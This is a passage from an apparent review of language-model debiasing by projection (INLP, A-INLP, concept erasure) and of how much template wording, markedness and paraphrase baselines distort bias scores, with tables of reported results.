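The repetition corrects for a poor first estimate. In the two-dimensional example, a second classifier would find the remaining difference along (−0.6, 0.8), but removing that direction would erase all remaining content and leave every sentence at (0, 0). A real representation has hundreds of dimensions, so each removal erases a smaller share of the content, but the losses add up over many rounds.

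Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using 7,500 words that lean male, 7,500 that lean female and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier separated the male words from the female ones with 100% accuracy before debiasing and 49.3% after 35 rounds, which is no better than guessing. A small neural network, which can use curved boundaries, still reached 85.0% after debiasing. This is consistent with INLP's guarantee, which covers only linear classifiers, but most of the gender information evidently remained.

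They also concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, whereas earlier methods had removed one or a few. The number of directions depends on the information being removed. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of how models memorise answers, used INLP to remove an intermediate fact from a model's internal states and needed no more than three rounds.

The choice of fitting sentences matters partly because more varied sentences let projection remove more directions. The weights of a standard linear SVM are a weighted sum of its training examples, so a classifier trained on only 200 different templates can only find directions within the space that those 200 vectors span. However many rounds INLP runs, it will remove at most 200 of GPT-2's 768 directions and leave any group information outside that space in place.

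### A-INLP: projection while the model writes

Liang and colleagues adapted INLP to text generation in 2021 and called the result A-INLP, for autoregressive INLP. They trained its group classifier on templates, natural contexts and partial sentences.

They ran 80 rounds of projection for gender and 50 for religion, by which point accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing. Each classifier has three weight vectors, one per class, so 80 rounds can remove up to 240 of the 768 directions, nearly a third. With only 2,940 training contexts for so many dimensions, a classifier can also pick up directions that separate those contexts by chance, and INLP would remove those directions too.

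Accuracy at the level of guessing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hai and Li derived the share of texts that must carry a group word before a test comparing two groups can reliably detect any group information. It is roughly

2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s · √n),

where n is the number of test texts, s is the separation between the groups among texts that name one, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how reliable the test should be. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.49. With 600 texts and a separation of 2, about 10% of the texts need a group word. Once projection has reduced the separation to 0.5, the share rises to about 42%. If many natural contexts lost their group word when the researchers cut them, a classifier could fall to the level of guessing before the information had gone.

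The finished projection P enters the formula for the next word. In the notation used earlier, the debiased probabilities are

p̂(w | c) = exp(e(w) · P f(c)) / Σ exp(e(v) · P f(c)).

A-INLP then mixes these with the original model's probabilities p*:

p(w | c) = α · p̂(w | c) + (1 − α) · p*(w | c).

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 1 applies the projection in full. If the original model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.60 after a sentence about a man, the debiased model gives it 0.45, and α is 0.7, the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.495.

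The researcher can choose a single α or have it calculated afresh before every word. The calculation uses the list of 500 group-linked words. Annotators had judged that 32% of the top 100 words for Muslims, such as "terror", showed severely negative bias. From the likeliest next words, the method picks out those on the list and computes

α = Σ p*(w) · q(w) / Σ p*(w),

where q(w) measures how far the word lies along the group directions in GloVe. Suppose "captain" has a probability of 0.3 and a q of 0.8, and "president" has 0.1 and 0.4. Then α = (0.24 + 0.04) / 0.4 = 0.7.

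Liang and colleagues intended α to be large when many of the likely next words are group-linked. The formula doesn't quite do this, because it divides by the total probability of the listed words. If "captain" had a probability of 0.003 and "president" 0.001, α would still be 0.7, provided both were among the words considered. The debiasing can therefore be strong even where the model was very unlikely to write a group-linked word.

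### Results on templates and StereoSet

Liang and colleagues measured regard in continuations of Sheng and colleagues' templates. Each figure is the difference between men and women in the share of continuations with positive, neutral or negative regard, so zero is best.

| Templates | Regard | GPT-2 | A-INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Positive | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Respect | Neutral | 0.134 | 0.000 |
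| Respect | Negative | 0.160 | 0.003 |
| Occupation | Positive | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Occupation | Neutral | 0.088 | 0.046 |
| Occupation | Negative | 0.084 | 0.034 |

The difference almost vanished on the respect templates and roughly halved on the occupation templates, except that the small difference for positive regard rose slightly. But the group classifier had been trained on these templates, so the projection was fitted partly on the test sentences, which strongly favoured the method.

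StereoSet depends less on the fitting sentences. The table includes plain INLP, which applies the full projection before every word. For religion, each method appears twice because the researchers trained the projection for both 30 and 15 epochs, which probably means rounds. For gender, they report two runs of A-INLP without saying how they differ.

| Items | Method | Language modeling score (ideal 100) | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | icat (ideal 100) |
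|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-2 | 88.46 | 58.02 | 74.27 |
| Religion | INLP, 30 epochs | 82.83 | 55.91 | 73.04 |
| Religion | A-INLP, 30 epochs | 89.13 | 54.57 | 80.97 |
| Religion | INLP, 15 epochs | 86.64 | 50.16 | 86.36 |
| Religion | A-INLP, 15 epochs | 88.55 | 49.98 | 88.51 |
| Gender | GPT-2 | 93.28 | 62.67 | 69.65 |
| Gender | A-INLP, one run | 92.14 | 61.87 | 70.26 |
| Gender | A-INLP, the other run | 91.68 | 60.56 | 72.32 |

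For religion, the better run brought the stereotype score almost exactly to 50 and raised icat from 74.27 to 88.51 without lowering the language modeling score. For gender, the better run raised icat only from 69.65 to 72.32 and moved the stereotype score about a sixth of the way to 50.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from the quality of the group classifiers. The religion classifier was trained on far fewer natural contexts and was slightly less accurate, yet its projection worked much better on StereoSet. Fewer epochs also gave a better stereotype score for religion, although Liang and colleagues found elsewhere that more rounds of projection reduce bias further. Because the results are so sensitive to the settings, the 88.51 is best read as the top of a range.

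Human readers noticed much less change than was measured on StereoSet, where the religious stereotypes seemed to have gone. Five annotators rated continuations about different religions from 1 to 5. Average fairness rose from 3.93 for GPT-2 to 4.00 for A-INLP, while clarity fell from 4.97 to 4.93 and content from 4.99 to 4.93. The gap in fairness between religions, measured on matching prompts, narrowed from 0.74 to 0.59, so about four-fifths of it remained.

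### Natural contexts were harder

Liang and colleagues found bias "significantly harder to detect and mitigate" in natural contexts. They plot these results as fairness against language quality. Only the classifier trained on the full mixture worked well enough on natural contexts, and they saw a lot of room for improvement. They base this ranking on the accuracy of the three classifiers. They don't report bias scores for A-INLP with each classifier, which would show directly how much the choice of fitting sentences affects debiasing.

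A more accurate classifier also has a drawback if its added accuracy comes from topics associated with a group, because projection then removes information about those topics along with information about the group. As the researchers increased the number of rounds, bias fell further, but so did the quality of the language.

Full projection also damaged the writing. In GPT-2, the scores of different next words for a given context lie close together, and the probabilities depend exponentially on those scores. If projection raises one word's score by 3 relative to another's, it multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 20. Liang and colleagues saw rare and irrelevant words become probable while sensible ones became less so. On the religion items, plain INLP with 30 epochs lost 5.6 points of language modeling score and ended with a lower icat than the original GPT-2. They addressed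 this by using α to mix in the original probabilities.

Several other attempts also fell short:

- Estimating group directions from whole sentences, as SENT-DEBIAS does, was much harder than estimating them from words and gave less stable results. They therefore used word vectors to select the contexts.
- Calculating α from GPT-2's own word vectors ran into the same trouble with common words as the word list had, so they used GloVe here too. But many of GPT-2's tokens are pieces of words that GloVe doesn't contain, and for these the method can't tell whether the word is group-linked.
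- A gentler variant, which subtracts a few fixed directions instead of running INLP, preserved the language well. In the main text they call it another effective version of their approach, but in the appendix they write that it "is not that effective at improving fairness".

### Independent re-tests

Meade and colleagues re-tested INLP, SENT-DEBIAS and three other techniques in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021). They fitted both projection methods on Wikipedia sentences. On BERT, the average gender effect in SEAT fell from 0.620 to 0.204 with INLP and to 0.434 with SENT-DEBIAS. Liang and colleagues reported a much lower starting value for BERT, 0.354, so the scores are only comparable within each study.

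The methods helped little beyond that case. Neither improved GPT-2's gender score on SEAT, and both had weak effects on racial and religious bias. Both also made GPT-2 worse at predicting the next word. Its perplexity rose from 30.2 to 42.5 with INLP and to 65.5 with SENT-DEBIAS. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.

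Meade and colleagues warn that a model can score as less biased simply because it has become worse at modeling language. On StereoSet, for example, a model that chooses at random prefers the stereotype half the time, which gives it the ideal stereotype score of 50. StereoSet's icat score guards against this.

The survey supports the view that projection can work on BERT when it is fitted on natural text. It can't show that natural text works better than templates, because every projection it tested was fitted on Wikipedia text. The five techniques in the survey did not include A-INLP, so it doesn't confirm A-INLP's StereoSet results.

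Another comparison shows that hiding group information is not the same as treating groups equally. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) compared INLP with adversarial training, in which a model learns its task while a second network tries to detect the group from the model's representation. The true positive gap below is the difference between groups in how often the model correctly identifies positive cases. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

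| Measure | INLP | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the main task | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| Accuracy of predicting the group from the representation | 66.6 | 84.3 |
| Accuracy of predicting the group from the model's answers | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| True positive gap | 25.1 | 13.0 |

INLP hid the group much better in the representation, but its answers revealed more about the group and treated the groups less equally. Ravfogel and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that ignoring the group does not always guarantee equal error rates, though they found that the two tend to occur together. They also suggested training each round's classifier on people from a single profession, since a projection that hides gender across a whole dataset may not hide it among nurses.

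### Concept erasure since then

Later researchers treated projection debiasing as a case of concept erasure, the removal of any chosen property from a representation, and found exact solutions for linear erasure. One is LEACE (2023), which changes representations so that a linear classifier can only guess the concept. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) used LEACE to remove the distinction between political and non-political content. Such methods compute the solution from the data in one step, so they don't need the dozens of classifiers that INLP trains.

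Nonlinear classifiers remain a problem, as they were in the test with word vectors. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and used the network's gradients to move each representation to a point where the network can't distinguish the groups. This should preserve more of the content because it doesn't remove whole dimensions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the nonlinear case as largely an open problem, and cautioned that nonlinear changes to a representation may damage unrelated information. It therefore used linear projections, but chose them to counter nonlinear classifiers.

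*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) aims to limit side effects by protecting the information a task needs, and *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) aims to remove the need for group labels. Debiasing without labels would be useful for natural text, which rarely comes with reliable group labels.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still includes INLP among its baselines. Its method erases concepts and can also change a concept's value in a representation, for instance from male to female, with the aim of leaving the rest unchanged. One of its test sets, Bias in Bios, contains biographies labelled with occupation and gender, which are closer to ordinary text than SEAT's templates.

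An exact solution holds only for the kind of text it was fitted on. Suppose the averages of the two groups differ along (0.8, 0.6) in templates and along (1, 0) in natural text. Removing (0.8, 0.6) makes the group averages identical in templates, so a linear classifier trained on projected templates does no better than chance. In natural text, 60% of the distance between the averages remains, as in the two-dimensional example. Even with an exact method, debiasing natural text requires fitting sentences that resemble it.

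## How much of a bias score comes from the template?

Most of the evidence that debiasing works comes from scores on templates, so it can be no more reliable than those scores. Part of a bias score comes from the template rather than from how the model treats a group. The template's wording can raise or lower the score, the template may name a group that writers usually leave unnamed, and models change some of their answers after almost any edit. In some tests of current models, these effects are about as large as the difference between groups, while in others a clear difference remains after researchers account for them.

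### Rewording the sentence

Seshadri and colleagues ran the best-known test of how template wording affects bias scores in 2022, using RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. They rewrote templates from earlier bias tests by hand, changing the tense, switching between active and passive voice, substituting synonyms or adding phrases that didn't change the main content. A small group of language-processing experts then voted on which versions to keep.

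One test measured sentiment, with templates such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]". For each template, a t-test compared the model's scores for sentences about men and sentences about women. The result put the template into one of three categories: more positive for men, more positive for women, or no significant difference. Of 40 rewordings of seven templates, 13 fell into a different category from the original template. Nine lost a significant advantage for men, three gained one, and one switched to an advantage for women.

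A small change in a template's score can move it across the significance threshold, so the 13 category changes were not necessarily large effects. The direction was also fairly stable, with 28 of the 40 rewordings showing an advantage for men. But a researcher who picked just one of the 40 at random would have had about a one-in-four chance of reporting no significant bias.

The fill-in test was far less stable. Its template is "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", where the target is a word such as "he" or "she" and the attribute is a personality trait. The score is the share of traits that the model links more strongly with the male word.

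| Wording | Positive traits linked to men | Negative traits linked to men |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "was" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "can be described as" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

RoBERTa links most traits with women when the template uses "is" and with men when it uses "was". Positive and negative traits moved together, so the verb seems to have changed how readily the model links men with traits in general.

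Using many test sentences does not prevent this problem. In another of the tests, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. All of the roughly two million items come from one template, and the correct answer is always "neutral". When Seshadri and colleagues changed the template from active to passive, the gap between women and men in how often the model answered "neutral" reversed direction, from −0.114 to 0.175.

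Seshadri and colleagues did not require strict paraphrases, and some of these rewordings change the meaning a little. For example, "She was kind" may suggest that she no longer is. RoBERTa is also small and old by current standards, so the size of these swings is weak evidence of how much scores would change in current models.

*BiAxisBias* offers stricter paraphrases and newer models. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, showed eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 200 statements that express stereotypes. They asked for a yes or no in five ways:

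- Do you agree with this statement?
- Is this a statement you agree with?
- Would you say that you agree with this statement?
- Do you agree with the claim expressed in this statement?
- Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?

Eight models and 200 statements make 1,600 combinations. In 274 of them (17.1%), the answer changed at least once across the five questions.

Some of those changes would have happened without rewording. Gan and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely word, but repeated calls still gave different answers. On a subset of 320 combinations, answers changed in 6.3% of cases across three identical calls and in 10.5% across three different wordings, so about 60% of the instability appeared without rewording. The difference of 4.25 percentage points has a 95% interval of 0.97 to 7.47. When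 the researchers treated the eight models as a sample from a wider population, the interval widened to include zero. Rewording changed answers in this set, but the effect may not hold for every model.

Every model's overall score changed with the wording of the question. The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 14 for LLaMA-3 70B. The models' rankings were more stable. Under each of the first four questions, at most one of the 28 pairs of models was ordered differently from the overall ranking. The fifth question reversed four pairs, but no model moved by more than two places. GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest score under all five questions.

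Changing the task altered the rankings more. Gan and colleagues recast the 200 statements in the styles of four existing benchmarks, including StereoSet, and nine of the 28 pairs changed order at least once. For five of those pairs, the difference was statistically clear in both directions. So a ranking that stays the same when a question is reworded may still change when the type of question does.

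The required form of the answer also affects the score. In a separate experiment, each model had to choose an option and give a reason. In 31.2% of the usable responses, the model chose the stereotyped option but gave a reason that three judging models did not classify as endorsing the stereotype. The reverse happened in 3.0%. A template that accepts only a choice would count the entire 31.2% as biased. Some of those choices probably reflect the lack of a better option, since several formats did not allow "neither".

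An average over many items can barely change even when many of the individual answers do. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) reworded 362 English test items, over half of them from StereoSet, mostly by machine-translating them into another language and back. Ten open models typically preferred the same continuation before and after only 70% of the time. Their average stereotype score, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically moved by only about 0.008, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Machine translation may have damaged some sentences, so careful paraphrases might preserve more than 70% of the choices. Even so, a claim about one sentence needs much more checking than a claim about the average.

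### When rewording changes whether a model answers

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, asked models to rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on matters such as residents' average intelligence. An unbiased model's ratings would be unrelated to local living conditions, so they measured the correlation between the ratings and infant mortality. A negative correlation means that places with higher infant mortality get lower ratings.

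Two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14, were tested on 500 places with four rewordings of the published prompt, to check whether the models looked fair only under that prompt. The table gives GPT-6 Luna's results for intelligence. The model received either a place's coordinates or its name.

| Prompt | Correlation, coordinates | Refused, coordinates | Correlation, place name | Refused, place name |
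|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.48 | 10% | −0.62 | 12% |
| Reworded introduction | −0.41 | 4% | −0.42 | 21% |
| Paraphrased topic | −0.58 | 0% | −0.60 | 8% |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.21 | 17% | −0.31 | 17% |
| Reversed scale, 0.0 highest | −0.49 | 61% | −0.01 | 36% |

The bias was no weaker under the published prompt than under the others, so there was no sign that anyone had tuned the model to that wording. With coordinates, reversing the scale did not change the correlation but raised refusals from 10% to 61%. With place names, the correlation vanished. Jev-1.14 never refused, and its correlation stayed between −0.72 and −0.90 in every version, so the effect of wording depends heavily on the model.

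Reversing a scale also makes the task harder, and a model that misreads the scale can look fair by accident. Wongso and colleagues checked for this by asking for ratings of things with known values, including infant mortality. On the reversed scale, Jev-1.14's infant mortality ratings were almost unrelated to the true figures. GPT-6 Luna passed the same check, so misreading the scale is less likely to explain its correlation of −0.01. Refusals may partly explain it, because that figure covers only the 64% of places the model rated.

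### Naming a group that writers leave unnamed

Rewording a template can push the bias score up or down, and averaging over many wordings reduces this error. Markedness may cause an error that goes the same way in every template, and averaging would not remove it.

Linguists call an expression "marked" when it states something that speakers normally leave unsaid. American writers tend to mention that a president is Black but write just "president" when the president is White. Similarly, writers may call a woman a "female CEO" and a man a "CEO". Readers infer the unstated race or gender. A template states the group every time, so it pairs "Black president" with "White president", a phrase that seldom occurs in ordinary text.

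Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that models classify template text as negative unusually often when it names White people. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), describes the experiments in detail. The researchers fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then tested the models on three sets of templates covering six racial groups. One set came from Sheng and colleagues. Another added a race to the Wikipedia job descriptions collected by Alnegheimish and colleagues, as in "A [RACE] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics."

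The main measure is the share of positive or neutral sentences that a model wrongly labels negative. A group's gap is its share minus the average over all groups. If a model mislabels 12% of such sentences about one group and the average is 8%, the gap is 4 points. The researchers calculated a gap in the same way for sentences wrongly labelled positive.

On the first set of templates, most models were significantly more likely to wrongly label a sentence negative when it was about a White person, and all of them were significantly less likely to wrongly label it positive. On the job descriptions, only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models clearly favored the negative label in this way, but all models were less likely to call a neutral sentence positive when it named a White person. The third set gave a similar but weaker pattern. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to be the cause, because the pattern mostly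 returned when the researchers prompted four of the models without any fine-tuning.

Kohankhaki and colleagues hypothesize an explanation for this finding. Models have seen little text that explicitly says someone is White, so these templates are unfamiliar and lead to more errors. They did not count such phrases in the training data or show that the gap grows as a phrase becomes rarer.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain all the results. Text naming African Americans often had similar gaps, although writers mention that group's race frequently. Prejudice in the training data could explain the gaps for African Americans while markedness explains those for White people, but the templates cannot separate the two. "White" may also appear in training text mainly in passages about racism and conflict, which would give the word a negative tone that has little to do with how models treat White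 people whose race nobody mentions.

Whichever explanation is right, the distortion can hide a model's bias as well as make an unbiased model look biased. Suppose a model mislabels 8% of harmless sentences as negative when they name no race. Bias raises this to 13% for sentences that say "Black", and the odd phrasing raises it to 12% for sentences that say "White". A test that compares the two finds a difference of 1 percentage point, although bias added 5. Adding more templates of the same kind would not help, because they would also say "White".

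A version of each sentence that names no race would reveal the problem. In the example, it would show that both groups are well above 8%. Kohankhaki and colleagues would rather not insert race at all and instead learn people's groups from metadata or from how they identify themselves. This requires text by or about real people, and such text differs in topic between groups.

### Comparing a group swap with a paraphrase

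Models are sensitive to wording even on subjects unrelated to social groups. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four models thousands of requests such as "Choose a random number" and looked for cases where a model kept repeating one answer. When they put the request into everyday scenarios, the model still favored that answer in only about a quarter of those cases. Part of the effect of a gender swap may likewise come from the change in wording.

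Yang and colleagues put this in terms of causal inference. A researcher wants to know the effect of a patient's gender but can only change the text, and a text can express gender in many ways. Each edit is therefore a compound treatment that changes vocabulary and word statistics along with gender. The measured effect equals the effect of gender only if every way of expressing it would give the same result, and models respond differently to different wordings. The paraphrase baseline estimates how much change a harmless edit would cause, like a placebo in a drug trial.

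The baseline paraphrase must change about as much of the text as the swap does. As GPT-5.2 paraphrased more of the words in a set of patient descriptions, from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 try up to 50 times per text to change the same percentage of tokens as the swap. For the gender edits in their main re-analysis, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of that target.

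The test then works prompt by prompt. Let p be the original prompt, p′ the version with the group changed and p″ the paraphrase. For each prompt i, they calculate

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″),

where d is the distance between the model's answer probabilities for two prompts. A positive value means that the swap changed the answer more than the paraphrase did. Over N prompts, the statistic is that of a one-sided paired t-test,

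t = mean(Δ) / (s / √N),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. With 100 prompts, a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10, t is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, and p is about 0.024.

Each part of this design has a reason. Pairing removes the differences between prompts, since a borderline case will react strongly to both edits. The test is one-sided because the claim is that the swap does more than the paraphrase. For d they use KL divergence or the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

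JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½ (P + Q),

which is symmetric and, with logarithms to base 2, lies between 0 and 1. For the doctor-and-nurse probabilities used earlier to illustrate KL divergence, it is about 0.07. Both measures use the full probabilities, and in simulations they detected effects that the flip rate missed. For the flip rate, which gives one number per dataset, Yang and colleagues resampled the prompts many times and counted how often the swap still came out ahead.

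The medical exam results reported earlier, in which the gender swap changed 14.9% of answers and the paraphrase 14.1%, came from the smaller of two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers less often but did show an effect of gender, with 7.4% changed by the swap and 6.0% by the paraphrase (p = 0.038). Without the paraphrase as a baseline, that effect would appear to be 7.4% instead of 1.4 percentage points, and the smaller model would seem more biased, although only the larger one reacted measurably to gender.

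The main re-analysis used MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient can manage at home. The study that introduced it had reported that models are more sensitive than human experts to changes in a patient's gender and style of writing. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, two Llama models and five measures. Because they ran so many tests, they required a p-value below about 0.004, so the t of 2 in the example above would have failed. Only five tests passed, all for a "colorful" style full of exclamations on the smaller model. No test showed an effect of gender.

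Two checks suggest that the method detects real effects and doesn't report false ones. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's, far more than the paraphrase did. Making the patient a year older changed almost none of the answers to that question.

MedPerturb found no gender effect, but this is weak evidence that none exists. One hundred cases are few for such a strict threshold. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, for example by making a patient sound less reliable, which would raise the baseline that the gender swap has to exceed. Repeating the identical prompt avoids that problem but is a much weaker control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the effect of the edit exceeded the variation between repeated answers, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase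 baseline.

### Size and direction

The distance in this test measures how far an answer moved, but not in which direction. A paraphrase moves some answers up and others down, while a bias moves them mostly in one direction. A small but consistent bias can therefore go undetected among larger random changes.

Yang and colleagues therefore used a signed test on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of real occupational biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, swapped the gender words, and fitted

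change in score = β × direction + error.

The score is the log-odds of "professor", the change is measured from the paraphrased biography, and the direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. For the larger model, β was about −0.49, so on a biography where the model was undecided, a swap to female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. The bias is statistically significant, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰, but it would rarely change the answer to this question. Most biographies leave little doubt about the occupation, and the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did.

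The distinction between signed and unsigned tests also matters for the re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 templated decisions, such as whether to approve an application, with a person's age, race and gender filled in. On the larger Llama model, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, twice the size of the effect in the biographies. Yet across 14 such comparisons, changing the person's group never moved the answers significantly further than a paraphrase did. These tests were unsigned because each comparison has a single reference profile, which fits the signed design less neatly. They measured how far the answers moved, but not whether they moved more consistently in one direction, as they would if the model were discriminating.

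The same kind of baseline works for comparisons other than group swaps. Kumar used reworded English items to judge differences between languages. Average stereotype scores were lower in all seven other languages than in English, by between 0.007 (Spanish) and 0.030 (Hindi). Rewording the English items moved the average by about 0.008, so the Spanish figure is not evidence of a difference between the languages.

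### What a sound template test needs

An evaluation can use several wordings without increasing the number of responses. Gan and colleagues drew repeated samples of 200 responses per model from a collection of 360 templates and compared each sample's score with the average over the whole collection. The templates were of 18 kinds and varied in task, tone and assigned role as well as wording.

| Kinds of template in the sample | Average error in the score (percentage points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
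|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 20.6% |
| 4 | 6.3 | 12.1% |
| 9 | 3.8 | 8.1% |
| 18 | 1.9 | 5.7% |

The samples in the first row used a single template for all 200 responses. Choosing templates and statements at random did about as well as deliberately covering all 18 kinds. Pure rewordings would probably bring a smaller gain, since they differ less from one another. The error is measured against this collection, so a low error doesn't guarantee a good estimate for prompts outside it. Edits that change the scene's place, period or audience should be tested separately, because they change more than the wording.

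The test needs two baselines. A paraphrase with the same number of changed words shows how much any edit of that size changes the model's output. A version that names no group shows whether mentioning any group changes the output. If the suspected bias has a direction, the comparison should keep the sign of the difference.

Reports should give the spread of scores across wordings alongside the average. An average of 30% means little if equivalent questions give scores from 23% to 37%, a range as wide as LLaMA-3 70B's. When comparing two models, it is better to calculate the difference between their scores under each wording and report how much that difference varies. The two models' scores may rise and fall together across wordings, so their ranges can overlap even if one model scores higher under every wording.

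Refusals should be reported separately, because a combined score can make a model look fairer when it is only refusing more often. Wongso and colleagues use a bias score that multiplies the correlation with infant mortality by the average spread of the ratings and by the square of the share of questions answered. For GPT-6 Luna's intelligence ratings from coordinates, the original prompt gives −0.48 × 0.10 × 0.90² ≈ −0.039, and the reversed scale gives −0.49 × 0.14 × 0.39² ≈ −0.010. The correlation barely changes and the ratings spread out slightly more, but the score shrinks by about three-quarters because the model answers 39% of the questions instead of 90%.

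Gan and colleagues leave refusals out of the score, which avoids rewarding them. The score can still mislead if a model refuses more often for some groups than for others, because the remaining answers then cover different cases for each group. Reporting the refusal rate for every wording and group would reveal any such difference, which may itself be a form of bias.

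## Do template tests predict bias in realistic use?

Averaging over many wordings and adding a paraphrase baseline make a template score more stable, but they don't show whether the score predicts what a model does when asked for a bedtime story or career advice. In the few direct comparisons, short tests predicted behaviour on longer tasks poorly. The longer tasks also gave inconsistent results, so a model may not have a single level of bias for a short test to predict.

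### Occupation templates and Wikipedia sentences

Alnegheimish and colleagues compared templates with edited Wikipedia sentences on four sizes of GPT-2. They turned sentences about 893 occupations into prompts such as "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". Their 17 templates were phrases like "The silversmith said that". After each prompt, they measured the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The model supplies the gender, so this design has no counterfactual pairs.

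The table gives the average gap, first with the occupation named and then with "person" in its place.

| GPT-2 version | Template, occupation | Template, "person" | Wikipedia, occupation | Wikipedia, "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Small | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Medium | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Large | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.038 | 0.050 |

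The gap was roughly three to five times as large with templates as with natural text, and most of the template gap had little to do with the occupation. Templates about a "person" still produced 56% to 77% of it. GPT-2 favours male pronouns by default, even without a prompt, and a four-word template provides little context to change that.

This doesn't make the Wikipedia figures more accurate. The gap also depends on how likely any pronoun is to come next, as three of the templates show:

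| Template | Gap between "he" and "she" | Probability of "he" divided by "she" |
|---|---|---|
| The [occupation] wanted that | 0.006 | 1.98 |
| The [occupation] slept because | 0.132 | 1.90 |
| The [occupation] drove because | 0.266 | 4.00 |

GPT-2 favours "he" about two to one in both of the first two rows, but the gap is 22 times as large in the second, since pronouns often follow "because" but rarely follow "wanted that". The researchers' first choice of ending for the Wikipedia prompts was "where", after which a definition can continue in many ways. The smaller gap for these prompts could therefore be partly due to fewer pronouns. Alnegheimish and colleagues don't report the ratio of "he" to "she" for these prompts, which would help to settle this.

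Natural sentences also contain details that templates leave out. Replacing "silversmith" with "person" removes the occupation from a template, but the Wikipedia prompt still describes someone who crafts objects from silver. Any remaining gap may come from the description as well as from the model's default. Because each occupation has its own description, a difference between two occupations may come from Wikipedia's wording.

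### Short tests against stories, personas and language exercises

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) asked whether a short test helps someone choose the least biased model for a real task. The test gives the model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is". It separately adds up the probabilities of male next words ("he", "his", "boy") and female ones, then rescales the two totals to sum to 1. It covers 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

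They compared it with three longer tasks about the same occupations:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be, say, an accountant
- a short persona of an accountant who uses an AI product, of the kind that designers write to picture their customers
- a simple paragraph about an accountant for someone learning English

Each model wrote 30 texts per task and occupation, except the Flan-PaLM models, which wrote 64. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. The count excluded texts without gendered pronouns.

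Three scores apply to both the short test and the long tasks. Let m be the male share for an occupation and f the female share. Let s be the share that fits the occupation's stereotype and a the share that goes against it. Averaged over all occupations,

neutrality = mean of |m − f|,

skew = mean of (m − f),

stereotype = mean of (s − a).

If a model makes 90% of carpenters male and 90% of nurses female, its neutrality score is 0.8, its skew is 0 and its stereotype score is 0.8. If it instead makes 90% of both groups female, its neutrality score is still 0.8, but its skew is −0.8 and its stereotype score is 0. The three scores measure different faults, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

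Lum and colleagues tested nine models, but GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide the next-word probabilities that the short test needs. The comparison therefore covers seven instruction-tuned models, three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Flan-PaLM. These are the rank correlations between the short test and each long task, where 1 means the same order of models and −1 the reverse:

| Long task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
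|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

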